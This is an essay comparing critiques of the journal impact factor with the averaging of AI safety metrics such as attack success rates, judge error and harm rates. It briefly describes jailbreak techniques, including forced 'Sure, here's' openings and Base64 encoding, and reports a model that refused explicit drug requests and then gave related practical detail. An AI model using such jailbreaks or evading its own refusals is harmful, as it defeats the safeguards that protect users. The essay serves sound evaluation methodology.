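# Averages of skewed AI safety metrics and the critique of the journal impact factor

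## Impact factors, attack success rates and what an average records

The journal impact factor is a yearly score for academic journals, calculated by dividing the number of citations a journal's recent articles received by the number of those articles. Universities, librarians and authors use it to rank journals. Critics have argued since the early 1990s that the score misdescribes a journal's articles, because a small share of them receive most of the citations.

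Researchers who test the safety of AI models often report a similar average, called the attack success rate. They send a model a set of harmful requests and calculate the share of answers that give the harmful help. A model may refuse one request almost every time and comply with another almost every time, so a single rate can combine very different cases, just as a journal's impact factor combines papers with very different citation counts.

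Impact factors and attack success rates are both averages, or means. A mean is the sum of all values divided by the number of values. Most of the criticism of the impact factor concerns what people conclude from a mean, so how much of it applies to AI safety metrics depends on which values go into each average and what a reader wants to learn from it.

### The journal impact factor

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher developed the impact factor to help choose journals for the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. *The Journal Impact Factor* (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018) traces the idea to 1963 and the first full listing, the *Journal Citation Reports*, to 1975. The company Clarivate now publishes the listing every year, and the 2026 edition covers 22,643 journals, according to *Journal Citation Report 2026 available* (Yeo, 2026).

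That edition gives each journal's score for 2025, under a definition set out in Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026):

$$\text{impact factor}_{2025} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to items the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

*Assess Your Research Impact*, a guide from VCU Libraries, calculates the 2024 impact factor of an example journal. The journal published 46 articles and reviews in 2022 and 44 in 2023, for a total of 90. In 2024, those from 2022 received 38 citations and those from 2023 received 67, for a total of 105. The impact factor is 105 / 90, or 1.17. The guide describes this as the citation frequency of the "average article", although no article has 1.17 citations.

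Impact factors for larger journals are calculated the same way. Larivière and Sugimoto recalculated the 2016 impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* from the citation database. They counted 26,570 citations to 869 articles and reviews, an average of 30.575 each, compared with the official figure of 30.410.

The impact factor is only approximately a mean, because its numerator includes citations to editorials, letters and news items while its denominator leaves those items out. This matters little for most journals, but *Nature* prints many such items, and Larivière and Sugimoto found that these items received 5,067 of its citations in 2016, about 7%. When they counted only the citations they could match to an article or review, *Nature*'s score fell from 40.1 to 33.2. Part of that drop is an artefact, because they also lost citations with a misprinted volume or page number, most of which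 were probably to real articles. Across all journals, the official and corrected scores are closely correlated (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit), so it is reasonable to treat the impact factor as a mean for most purposes.

Small journals have a different difficulty, because losing just a few citations can noticeably change their scores. Clarivate recently stopped counting citations to or from retracted papers, and it explains the change with two examples. A journal with 10 citations to 10 items loses two citations, and its score drops from 1.0 to 0.8. A journal with 4,810 citations to 1,015 items loses four, and its score stays at 4.7.

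### Attack success rates, judges and harm rates

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which a model was judged to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers measure it. They start with a list of base prompts, each of which states a harmful goal, such as getting help with a phishing website. They may send a prompt unchanged or turn it into a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent. Some crude jailbreaks add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or rewrite the request in Base64, a text encoding that is easy for computers to decode but hard for people.

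A judge then decides whether each answer counts as a failure of the model's safety training. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or a second AI model. Whatever it is, it takes a response *R* and the prompt *P* behind it and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. For *n* prompts with one answer each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

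where *J* is the judge's verdict. Adding up zeros and ones is the same as counting the ones, so three successes in ten prompts give (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + … + 0) / 10 = 0.3. Every percentage of this type is a mean, even though people seldom think of it as one.

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate normally measures the share of attack goals met, and a tester may make many attempts at one goal. When one success in N attempts is enough, the rate is usually called ASR@N, and it can rise a lot as N grows even if the model doesn't change.

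Developers often publish the refusal rate instead of the attack success rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every response other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%. These figures do not predict rates in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, gives refusal rates for another fixed set of jailbreaks and warns that the results do not represent real traffic. Attacker models wrote those prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models.

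A harm rate uses the same arithmetic to give the share of conversations, messages or users in which some defined harm occurs. Readers need to know which unit was used. For the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent the model single messages about suicide and self-harm and judged 99.30% of the answers harmless. It also ran long simulated conversations on the same subject and gave each a single mark, which was a pass only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. The model passed 60% of these. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the two figures were 100% and 94%. The difference between the single-message and conversation results is not meaningful, because the conversations were harder and the graders used a different rubric. But if a report gave only "a failure rate on self-harm" for the model without those instructions, the figure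 could be either 0.7% or 40%.

All these rates count verdicts, and judges make mistakes. Let α be the true share of successful attacks. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate a tester should then expect to see, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, is

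$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their illustration, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. But the measured rates average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge's mistakes are more often false alarms for the first and misses for the second. False alarms distort the measured rate more when real successes are rare. With a true rate of 1.44%, a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would give a measured rate of about 2.3%, and more than two fifths of the measured successes would be false.

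### A thousand prompts

Suppose the judge is perfect. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and work on the next. Each prompt therefore has a per-prompt success probability, the chance that one attempt produces the unwanted answer. Imagine a test set of 1,000 prompts in three groups, with one attempt on each prompt.

| Number of prompts | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes | Share of all expected successes |
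|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 6.25% |
| 90 | 5% | 4.5 | 31.25% |
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | mean 1.44% | 14.4 | 100% |

The mean success probability is 14.4 / 1,000, or 1.44%, but no prompt in the set has that probability. Nine hundred prompts have less than a tenth of the mean probability, and the ten most dangerous have more than sixty times the mean. Those ten prompts, 1% of the set, account for 62.5% of the expected successes.

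The median, which is the middle value when all the cases are sorted, gives a very different figure. Here it falls well inside the large group, so the median prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time. If someone rewrote the ten worst prompts so that they never worked, the mean would fall to 0.54% and the median would not change.

Such a gap between mean and median is a common sign of a skewed distribution, in which most values lie on one side of the mean and a long tail of rarer values lies on the other. Citation counts are skewed in the same direction. Larivière and Sugimoto found that in *Cell* and three other journals in biochemistry and molecular biology, only 28% to 29% of papers had at least as many citations as their journal's impact factor.

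Some skewed distributions also have a heavy tail, which thins out so slowly that rare extreme cases hold much of the total. Citation counts have no upper limit, so a new paper may always receive far more citations than any earlier one. Success probabilities cannot exceed 1. Ten prompts can still hold most of the total, as they do in the table, but a new prompt can add at most 1 to it.

The three rows of the table are subpopulations, groups of cases that each have their own typical rate. In real tests, a subpopulation might be a family of similar prompts, a language, a group of users or a setting where people use the model. Statisticians call the pooled distribution of such groups a mixture. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a set of 160 prompts on which models complied with between 31% and 52% of requests sent without any jailbreak. In a few categories, such as adult content, the share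 was as high as 80% to 94%. Many prompts in the adult category were harmless questions, such as one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. An overall rate from that set therefore combines real failures with acceptable answers.

### What survives the averaging

Multiplying a mean by the number of cases gives the total. For *Cell*, 30.575 citations times 869 papers is 26,570 citations, and for the prompts, 1.44% times 1,000 is 14.4 expected successes. The mean is therefore enough for anyone who needs only the total. A company that wants to know how many bad answers to expect from one pass through these 1,000 prompts can use the 1.44% and ignore the table.

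The mean does not, however, show how the total is divided among the cases. The set in the table has the same mean as a set in which all 1,000 prompts succeed 1.44% of the time, or one in which 16 prompts succeed 90% of the time and the other 984 never do. An engineer would treat these as three different problems, since the set with 16 successful prompts calls for a fix to those prompts, while the uniform set has no particular prompt to fix.

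This can happen with real models too. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models, took 49 answers to each prompt at each of 49 settings, and used the answers to estimate each prompt's success probability. As they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, the mean success probability stayed near 20% until the highest temperatures. Meanwhile, many prompts became less likely to succeed, and others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

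Seeing this required sampling each prompt repeatedly. A journal's citation counts are recorded paper by paper, so anyone with access to the database can plot the full distribution behind an impact factor. An ordinary safety test tries each prompt once and yields only a list of zeros and ones. One run of the set in the table would produce about 14 ones, and so would one run of the set in which every prompt has a 1.44% success rate. A tester also couldn't tell from a single success whether the prompt works nine times in ten or one time in twenty.

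Published breakdowns recover some of the lost detail. Anthropic averaged its single-message tests of Claude Fable 5.1 over 16 policy areas and seven languages and reported that 94.67% of answers were harmless. Its separate figures for child safety (99.90%), suicide and self-harm (99.30%) and disordered eating (95.69%) are all higher, so at least one other area must be lower. Illegal substances is probably one such area. In the system card, Anthropic attributes most of the decline since the previous release, Claude Opus 5, to questions on that subject, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail.

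Critics of the impact factor often treat several different criticisms as one. The first is that it does not describe the typical article, the criticism for which Per Seglen's 1992 work is best known. The second is that it is unstable, since a handful of citations can change it. The third is that it depends on what kinds of papers a journal publishes, because review articles attract more citations than other papers and some fields cite more than others. The fourth is that it supports wrong inferences about single papers, as when a hiring committee judges a paper by its journal, a use that VCU Libraries list as inappropriate. Evidence for one of these criticisms does little to establish the others, so each needs its own test, both for citations and for safety rates. For example, an attack success rate measured over a million attempts can be stable to three decimal places and still differ from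 the rate for every individual prompt in the set.

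## Whether an average describes the typical case

Critics who say that an impact factor does not describe a journal's typical article usually argue in three steps. First, citations within a journal are highly skewed. Second, because of this skew, few articles have a citation count near the journal's mean. Third, nobody should therefore use the mean to judge a single article or the person who wrote it. Citation data strongly support the first two steps. The third needs further support, and researchers who study citations disagree about whether the critics have provided it.

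### The evidence from citations

In *The skewness of science*, Seglen (1992) found that 15% of a journal's articles collected half of its citations, and that the most cited half collected nearly 90%. The argument became widely known among doctors through *Why the impact factor of journals should not be used* (Seglen, 1997), published in the *British Medical Journal*. In that paper, he plotted the citation rates of articles in three biochemistry journals and found only a few near the mean. He wrote that the most cited half were cited ten times as often as the other half, although a split of 90% to 10% is nine to one. If an evaluator gives every article the journal's score, he wrote, even uncited articles get "full credit for the impact of the few highly cited articles".

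Later counts covered far more journals and support his finding. If citations were distributed symmetrically, about half of a journal's articles would reach the mean. Larivière and Sugimoto found that at least half of the articles reached the impact factor in only 141 of the journals that had one in 2016, or 1.3%. In nearly three quarters of the journals, between 20% and 40% of the articles did.

*A simple proposal for the publication of journal citation distributions* (Larivière, Kiermer et al., 2016) plots the full citation distributions for 11 journals. Between 65% and 76% of the papers had fewer citations than their journal's impact factor, according to a summary in *Is the tide turning against journal impact factors* (Wareham, 2016). Larivière and colleagues also found that the distributions overlap extensively, so a paper in a journal with a low impact factor can easily have more citations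 than a paper in a journal with a high one.

Eugene Garfield, who helped create the impact factor, wrote in *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* that using the score to estimate the citations of individual papers is "rather dubious" because citation distributions are so skewed. He thought evaluators should ideally read each article, but he still defended the score as a way to compare journals.

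The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), which grew out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers in December 2012, is the most prominent statement of the conclusion. It lists skewed citation distributions first among the impact factor's deficiencies. Its general recommendation is that nobody use journal-based metrics as a substitute measure of an article's quality, to assess a scientist's contributions, or in decisions on hiring, promotion or funding.

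Seglen also found that the citation rates of individual scientists' articles often correlated poorly with the impact factors of the journals they had published in. The same mismatch can occur for whole countries. Based on the journals they appeared in, Turkish articles on general medicine from 1989 to 1993 should have had 1.3 times the world average of citations, but they had only 0.3 times that average.

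Seglen (1992) himself stated an exception in *How representative is the journal impact factor?* Journal averages can predict the citations of 50 to 100 articles pooled at random, because the high and low counts offset each other. But one scientist's publications are not a random sample, and neither are Turkey's. This lack of randomness is a better argument against judging people by their journals than the skew is, because it would still apply if citation counts were symmetric.

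### Equal medians and unequal means

*The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet, 2009) gives an example of two journals with the same mean but very different citation distributions. Journal A has four papers with 1, 1, 1 and 97 citations, while Journal B has four papers with 25 each. Both means are 25, but a randomly chosen paper from A has more citations than one from B only a quarter of the time.

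Franceschet then looked at two real journals in computing and engineering, *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* and *IEEE Transactions on Computers*. By August 2009, articles from 1997 to 1999 had received an average of 26 citations in the first journal and 13 in the second, but the median was 8 in both. If someone draws one article at random from each journal, the one from *Information Theory* has more citations 50.7% of the time, fewer 45.5% of the time, and the same number 3.8% of the time.

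The twofold gap in means is almost no help in predicting which of two articles has more citations. It does reflect a real difference between the journals, since the 364 articles in *Information Theory* collected roughly 9,500 citations and the 375 in *Computers* roughly 4,900. Franceschet wrote that a librarian who could afford only one of the two invented journals should buy B. That is debatable, because the library would lack the paper with 97 citations, which may be the one most readers ask for. He also recommends the median as a better summary of skewed citation counts, but for *Information Theory* and *Computers* it would hide the difference in totals.

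Sometimes the mean and the median lead to the same conclusion. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Citation distribution* (2016) used data from Larivière and colleagues to compare *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*. The means were 8.147 and 7.856, both medians were 6, and in both journals the middle half of the papers had between 3 and 10 citations. The post concluded that one could already see from the two impact factors, with far less effort, that the journals were much alike. But Larivière and colleagues were mainly concerned with how assessors use the score. One of them explained in *Pride and Prejudice and journal citation distributions*, a post on the blog Occam's Typewriter, that they wanted assessors to concentrate on the merits of individual papers. Occam's Typewriter reported that Clarivate later began to release the distributions itself.

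### Waltman and Traag's reply

In *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, Waltman and Traag (2017) of Leiden University accept all of these numbers but reject the claim that statistics alone rule out using the impact factor. They take no position on whether committees should use it.

They point out that a mean is unrepresentative when the values are spread widely around it, whether or not the distribution is skewed. Statisticians measure this spread by the variance. If half of a journal's papers have 5 citations and half have 35, the distribution is symmetric, but no paper has close to the mean of 20 citations. A journal in which nine papers have 10 citations and one has 12 has a skewed distribution, but its mean of 10.2 describes every paper well.

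Their main argument is that committees seldom care about citations themselves and use them as an imperfect sign of an article's value, which might mean its quality, influence or usefulness. An article's own citation count may be so unreliable a sign that the journal's average is a better guide.

They illustrate this with 200 articles, 100 of high value and 100 of low value. Journal A published 80 of the high-value articles and 20 of the low-value ones, and journal B published the rest. A committee wants to pick out the high-value articles but can see only which journal published each article and whether it is highly cited. Suppose first that citations are 90% accurate, meaning that 90% of high-value articles are highly cited and 90% of low-value articles are not. Journal A then has 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 highly cited articles, and journal B has 26. At 70% accuracy, the numbers are 62 and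 38, so journal A has the higher impact factor in both cases.

| | Citations right 90% of the time | Citations right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited articles in journal A | 74 | 62 |
| Highly cited articles in journal B | 26 | 38 |
| High-value articles found by picking the 100 highly cited ones | 90 | 70 |
| High-value articles found by picking all 100 in journal A | 80 | 80 |

The committee does better by looking at each article's own citation count when citations are accurate, and by looking only at the journal when they are inaccurate. The journal's result stays at 80 because the errors largely cancel over 100 articles, and journal A still comes out ahead.

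Using the same numbers, a committee can compare a rarely cited article in journal A, the better journal, with a highly cited article in journal B. If citations are right 70% of the time, 24 of the 38 rarely cited articles in A are of high value (63%), compared with 14 of the 38 highly cited articles in B (37%), so the committee should prefer the article in A. If citations are right 90% of the time, the percentages are 31% and 69%, and it should prefer the article in B.

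Which case is closer to reality depends on why citations are skewed. Articles in the same journal may differ greatly in value, and citations may reflect them. Or the articles may be of similar value, and luck may produce the skew, since papers that already have citations tend to attract more. Waltman and Traag give reasons to believe either explanation. Peer review sets a minimum standard, and authors try to avoid journals that publish much weaker work, which should make a journal's articles more alike. But peer review makes mistakes, and a large journal can hardly publish only articles of similar value. They conclude that the answer probably varies by field and journal.

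They also ran simulations with 2,000 articles and 20 journals, in which authors submitted to the most prestigious journal first and each journal accepted the 100 articles that its reviewers rated highest. An article's citations equalled its value multiplied by a random factor:

$$c_i = v_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_c^2 = 1.3$$

Here *v* is value, *ε* is luck, and the two σ² terms are the variances of their logarithms. Because the sum is fixed, more luck means less variation in value, and citations across the whole field are equally skewed in every run. The test compared how many of the most valuable 10% of articles each measure identified. The impact factor did better than citation counts at every level of luck when reviewers were perfectly accurate, and always did worse when they were very inaccurate. With moderately accurate reviewers, it did better once luck was large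 enough. Either measure could therefore do better at the same overall skew, which is strong evidence that skew alone does not determine which one is better.

A weighted average of the two measures did better still. With moderately accurate reviewers, giving 25% of the weight to the impact factor and 75% to the article's own citations beat citations alone, except where luck played almost no part. Waltman and Traag report that Italy's national research assessment already does something similar, giving the journal more weight for recent articles, which have had little time to collect citations. Garfield was less worried about recent articles, because papers that achieve high impact usually get citations within months. Early citations therefore help a committee spot exceptional papers, but they are little help in judging the rest.

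The reply's weak point is its assumption that citation errors cancel within a journal. This holds if luck affects each article separately, but not if publication in a famous journal itself brings citations. Larivière and Sugimoto describe a study of identical papers published in two different journals. The copy in the higher-scoring journal received on average twice as many citations. The copies had the same value, so the journal must have caused at least part of the difference.

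Seglen had found no effect of a journal's prestige on its papers' citations. He compared two groups of authors who published in similar journals, one with twice the citation rate of the other, and the ratio stayed at two across journals with low and high impact factors. If prestigious journals added a fixed number of extra citations to every paper, the ratio should have fallen as the impact factor rose. But a journal that doubled every paper's citations would leave the ratio unchanged, so his result is compatible with the later finding of an effect. Waltman and Traag acknowledge that a better model would let a journal's past impact factor influence its articles' citations.

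Real evaluations have not resolved the matter either. In a British exercise that Waltman and Traag cite, journal-level scores and article citations agreed about equally well with reviewers' judgments. But the reviewers could see where each article had appeared, which may have influenced them. Waltman and Traag also accept that using the impact factor may distort how scientists and editors behave, even if it is statistically defensible. DORA's recommendation can still be defended on those grounds, but the argument from skew requires evidence that a journal's articles differ widely in value.

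### Inferences from a group to its members

Another objection to judging articles by their journals does not involve skew. Such judgments commit the ecological fallacy, inferring facts about a member from facts about its group. Waltman and Traag quote Loet Leydesdorff, Paul Wouters and Lutz Bornmann, who compare this to judging a child's mathematical ability by the child's class. A child can be weak in mathematics and still belong to the best class in the district.

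The comparison is correct, but it shows only that the class average guarantees nothing about the child. Someone who has to guess without seeing the child's work would be right to guess above the district average. The guess becomes unreasonable if that person treats it as a fact about the child, or sticks to it after seeing a long run of poor test results. Waltman and Traag answer the objection the same way they answer the argument from skew. How misleading the group average is depends on how much the members differ and on what else the evaluator knows.

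Both sides of this dispute matter for AI safety. When a developer publishes one safety score for a model, it can be a mistake for a reader to apply that score to a particular user or prompt, or to ignore it.

### One safety score for different users

Medical and financial advice provides the clearest case for the critics. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a safety score for an AI model's advice still holds once the judge knows who will follow it. The questions covered four health themes and four financial ones, and were modelled on real Reddit requests for advice, with all personal details left out. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

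People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile. Only the information given to o3 differed between the two ratings.

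The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. For users with medium vulnerability, financial advice scored about the same as for a generic user, but health advice fell to 4. For users with high vulnerability, all three models' scores fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both fields.

The gap narrowed but did not disappear when questions included details of the user's circumstances, as they often do in practice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were very similar, and the choice between them made no significant difference. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the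 generic score.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts and used only three profiles per vulnerability level for each theme. A judge told that a client is poor and isolated might mark down almost any advice. Finding out how much of the two-point drop is real would require expert ratings. The direction of the gaps is more credible than their exact size because it was consistent across models and subjects.

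Critics of the journal impact factor complain that the mean fits few of the articles, but an average safety score can fit most users and still be wrong for the people whom bad advice could hurt most. Suppose that 80% of the people asking for health advice have low vulnerability and an average score of 5, 15% have medium vulnerability and a score of 4, and 5% have high vulnerability and a score of 3. The mean is 4.75 and the median is 5. Both describe the typical user well but overstate the score for highly vulnerable users, who would not be helped by a better description of the typical case.

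An evaluator who sorts users into levels of vulnerability still relies on group averages. The score of 3 is an average over several invented clients, and a real person with debts and a chronic illness may be better or worse off than they are. The 3 is still a better estimate for that person than the generic 5, because the invented clients resemble the person more closely.

### A prompt with five clean attempts

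Waltman and Traag's reply has a close parallel in the testing of single prompts. Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak prompt five times and the model refuses every time. Those attempts alone suggest a success probability of zero, but the prompt belongs to a family of similar prompts whose average success probability is 10%. Five refusals are weak evidence against a 10% success probability, because a prompt that works one time in ten would fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

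To combine the two pieces of information, the tester needs to know how much the prompts in the family differ. The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this. It covers quantities between 0 and 1 and has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, with a mean of *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, the mean is 10% and the density at a success probability *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)⁸. Most prompts then rarely work and a few work often, so the distribution is skewed, with a median of 7.4%.

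A prompt with success probability *p* produces five refusals in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. By Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies this by the density for the family:

$$(1-p)^8 \times (1-p)^5 = (1-p)^{13}$$

This is a beta distribution with *a* = 1 and *b* = 14. Its mean is 1/15, so the best estimate of the prompt's success probability is 6.7%. There is a 5% chance that the true value is above 19%.

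For *s* successes in *n* attempts, the general formula is

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} \;+\; \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{s}{n}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the family's mean and the prompt's own rate. In this family, the mean counts as much as ten attempts. After five attempts without a success, the mean gets two thirds of the weight, and the estimate is 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 0% = 6.7%. After 50 attempts without a success, the estimate would be 1/60, or 1.7%.

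The difference matters when a tester has many prompts. In a set of 1,000 prompts from this family, about 643 would show no success in five attempts. Trying each of those once more would produce about 43 successes on average, but a tester who had recorded them all as harmless would expect none.

The family's mean can even be a better guide than the prompt's own record. With five attempts per prompt, the typical error (root mean square) is 12.8 percentage points using only the prompt's own rate, 9.0 using only the family's mean, and 7.4 using a combination of the two. At ten attempts, the prompt's own rate is about as accurate as the family's mean, and with more attempts it is more accurate. This matches the journal simulations, where the group average did well when individual records were noisy and a combination generally did best.

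Safety testers have an advantage over hiring committees because they can usually rerun a prompt, while nobody can republish an article under the same conditions to see whether bad luck explains its low citation count. If each attempt takes few resources, a tester can run a suspicious prompt a few hundred times and stop relying on the mean for its family of prompts. That mean is most useful when each attempt takes many resources, such as a long task that a person has to review.

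The family also has to be the right kind. The previous section's three sets of 1,000 prompts all had a mean success probability of 1.44%, but one was uniform, one had three groups of prompts, and in the last only 16 prompts ever worked. If a tester tries one prompt from each set once and all three attempts succeed, the best estimate of the prompt's success probability is still 1.44% for the uniform set, but it rises to 58% for the three-group set and 90% for the last set. A tester who knows only the mean cannot tell which estimate to use.

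## How mixing unlike groups produces a skewed distribution

When cases have different underlying rates, their pooled results form a mixture, which the citation literature often calls a "compound distribution". Mixtures explain how a journal can have many uncited articles and a few highly cited ones even if every article's citations arrive at random, and why we can't tell from an ordinary safety test how much its prompts differ.

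### From one citation rate to many

Suppose every article in a journal draws citations at the same rate, an average of 10 over some period, and each citation arrives independently of the others. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen at random at a steady rate. The probability that an article has exactly *x* citations is

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-m}\,m^{x}}{x!}$$

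where *m* is the mean. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so here it is also 10. About 96% of articles have between 4 and 16 citations, and only one in 22,000 has none.

Now suppose that 90 of the journal's 100 articles have a rate of 5 and the other ten have a rate of 55. The mean is still 10, but the ten articles collect 55% of the citations, and only about 13 of the 100 articles reach the mean. If λ is an article's own rate, the variance of the counts has two parts:

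$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{E}(\lambda) + \mathrm{Var}(\lambda)$$

The E(λ) term is the average random variation of articles around their own rates, which is 10. The Var(λ) term is the variance of the rates themselves, 0.9 × (5 − 10)² + 0.1 × (55 − 10)² = 225. The total variance is 235, far above the mean of 10. Statisticians use the term overdispersion for a variance larger than the Poisson model allows, and any difference between Poisson rates produces it.

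A long tail appears when most articles have low rates and a few have high ones. Overdispersion can also occur without a long tail. With fifty articles at a rate of 1 and fifty at 19, the variance would be 91, but the counts would form two humps of equal size.

Real articles have more than two rates, so statisticians often assume that the rates follow a gamma distribution. This is a smooth distribution over positive numbers, with a mean *m* and a shape parameter *k*. Its variance is *m*²/*k*, so a small *k* means very unequal rates. Poisson counts with gamma-distributed rates follow the negative binomial distribution:

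$$P(x) = \frac{\Gamma(x+k)}{x!\,\Gamma(k)}\left(\frac{k}{k+m}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{m}{k+m}\right)^{x}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X) = m + \frac{m^2}{k}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With *m* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, the variance is 10 + 100/0.5 = 210. The share of uncited articles is (0.5/10.5)^0.5, or 22%.

| | Every article has a rate of 10 | Rates vary, with *k* = 0.5 |
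|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 10 | 10 |
| Median citations | 10 | 4 |
| Variance | 10 | 210 |
| Uncited articles | 0.005% | 22% |
| Articles with 10 or more citations | 54% | 33% |
| Articles with 20 or more citations | 0.3% | 17% |

The right-hand column resembles a real journal much more closely. A third of its articles reach the mean, and Larivière and Sugimoto found that between 20% and 40% of articles do so in nearly three quarters of journals.

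### Overdispersion in loans and citations

Major Greenwood and Udny Yule developed the gamma-Poisson model in 1920 to describe accidents among women in British munitions factories, giving each worker her own accident rate. Bensman (2005), in *Urquhart's Law*, used it to explain why readers borrow some scientific journals far more than others. His data came from the Science Museum Library in London, which made 53,216 loans to outside organisations in 1956. Based on his estimate that the library held 18,000 titles, the mean was 2.96 loans per title and the variance was 134.29.

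If all the titles had shared one Poisson rate, 936 would have had no loans and 18 would have had ten or more. Bensman's figures are 12,368 with no loans and 1,251 with ten or more. The negative binomial comes much closer, predicting 1,625 titles with ten or more loans, but it predicts only 13 with at least 100 loans, and there were 60. It matches the number of unborrowed titles exactly only because Bensman used that number to fit the curve. That number is a rough estimate, since he had to assume that the library held about as many discontinued journals as current ones.

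Article citations show the same pattern. In *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts*, Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz (2025) studied 43,190 economics and business papers published from 2014 to 2021. The variance of the citation counts was larger than their mean, so they judged the Poisson distribution unsuitable and focused on the negative binomial.

Two fields can have almost the same mean citation count but very different overdispersion. Gómez-Déniz and Dorta-González (2024), in *Modeling citation concentration through a mixture of Leimkuhler curves*, counted five years of citations to articles from 2016. The mean was 13.81 in statistics and probability and 14.08 in operations research and management science, but the variances were 273.90 and 50.41.

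A formula in *Impact of heterogeneity on infection probability* (2024), a paper about doses of disease-causing organisms, turns such figures into an estimate of *k*:

$$k = \frac{m^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X) - m}$$

This gives a *k* of about 0.7 for statistics and 5.5 for operations research. The estimate for statistics depends heavily on one article with 908 citations, which accounts for 43% of that field's variance. Without that article, *k* would be about 1.3, which still means much more unequal rates than in operations research.

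*Classification and Powerlaws* (Leydesdorff and Bensman, 2009) gives a general reason to expect such outliers. Articles on a subject concentrate in a few journals and scatter thinly over many others, so no list of journals covers only one subject. The unrelated material in a subject category creates extreme values, which distort estimates and prevent a precise fit to any theoretical curve. Leydesdorff and Bensman would still keep these values, because the values help to show which groups the set contains. They advise against taking logarithms, the usual remedy for skew, when the boundaries of a set are unclear, because this shrinks the variance that separates the groups.

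### Impact factors in the natural and social sciences

In *Distributional differences of the impact factor*, Bensman (2008) examined how impact factors vary across journals. In the 2005 *Journal Citation Reports*, the scores of natural science journals followed a negative binomial type of distribution, while those of social science journals fitted a Poisson distribution. Both distributions were skewed, but the natural science scores were much more so, which Bensman attributed mainly to the larger role of review journals in those fields. In *Review Articles, Paradigms, and the Impact Factor* (2008), a mailing list message, he called the study exploratory and wrote that the social science scores had come close to failing the Poisson test.

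Social science articles may still draw citations at different rates despite this result, because Bensman tested journal averages, which vary much less by chance than single counts do. Suppose a journal publishes 50 articles and each draws citations at a Poisson rate of 2. Chance alone then gives its impact factor a variance of 2/50, or 0.04. If the impact factors of many journals of this size had a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, they would pass a Poisson test, but their variance would be fifty times what a shared Poisson rate would produce.

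Citation counts for individual articles confirm that citations in the social sciences do not follow a Poisson distribution. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016), in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, found that the most cited tenth of social science articles from 2010 received 45.1% of the citations. If every article had the same Poisson rate of 10, that tenth would receive about 16%, and even with a rate of 1 it would receive only about 30%. The share for all fields together was similar, at nearly half.

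A Poisson fit can be misleading for mathematics journals too. Bensman, Smolinsky and Pudovkin (2010), in *Mean citation rate per article in mathematics journals*, found that the journals' scores for one year fitted either a Poisson or a binomial distribution, as if the differences were mostly random. But the journals' rankings were stable over five years, which pointed to the negative binomial. If the journals had shared one rate, a high rank in one year would not have predicted a high rank five years later.

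### Heterogeneity and contagion

The mathematician William Feller pointed out in 1943 that two different processes lead to the negative binomial distribution, so a good fit to it does not prove that articles differ from the start. Under heterogeneity, cases have fixed but unequal rates, as in the model of factory accidents. Under contagion, each event makes further events more likely. According to Bensman, Feller called heterogeneity "apparent contagion" because independent events can look as if they cause one another.

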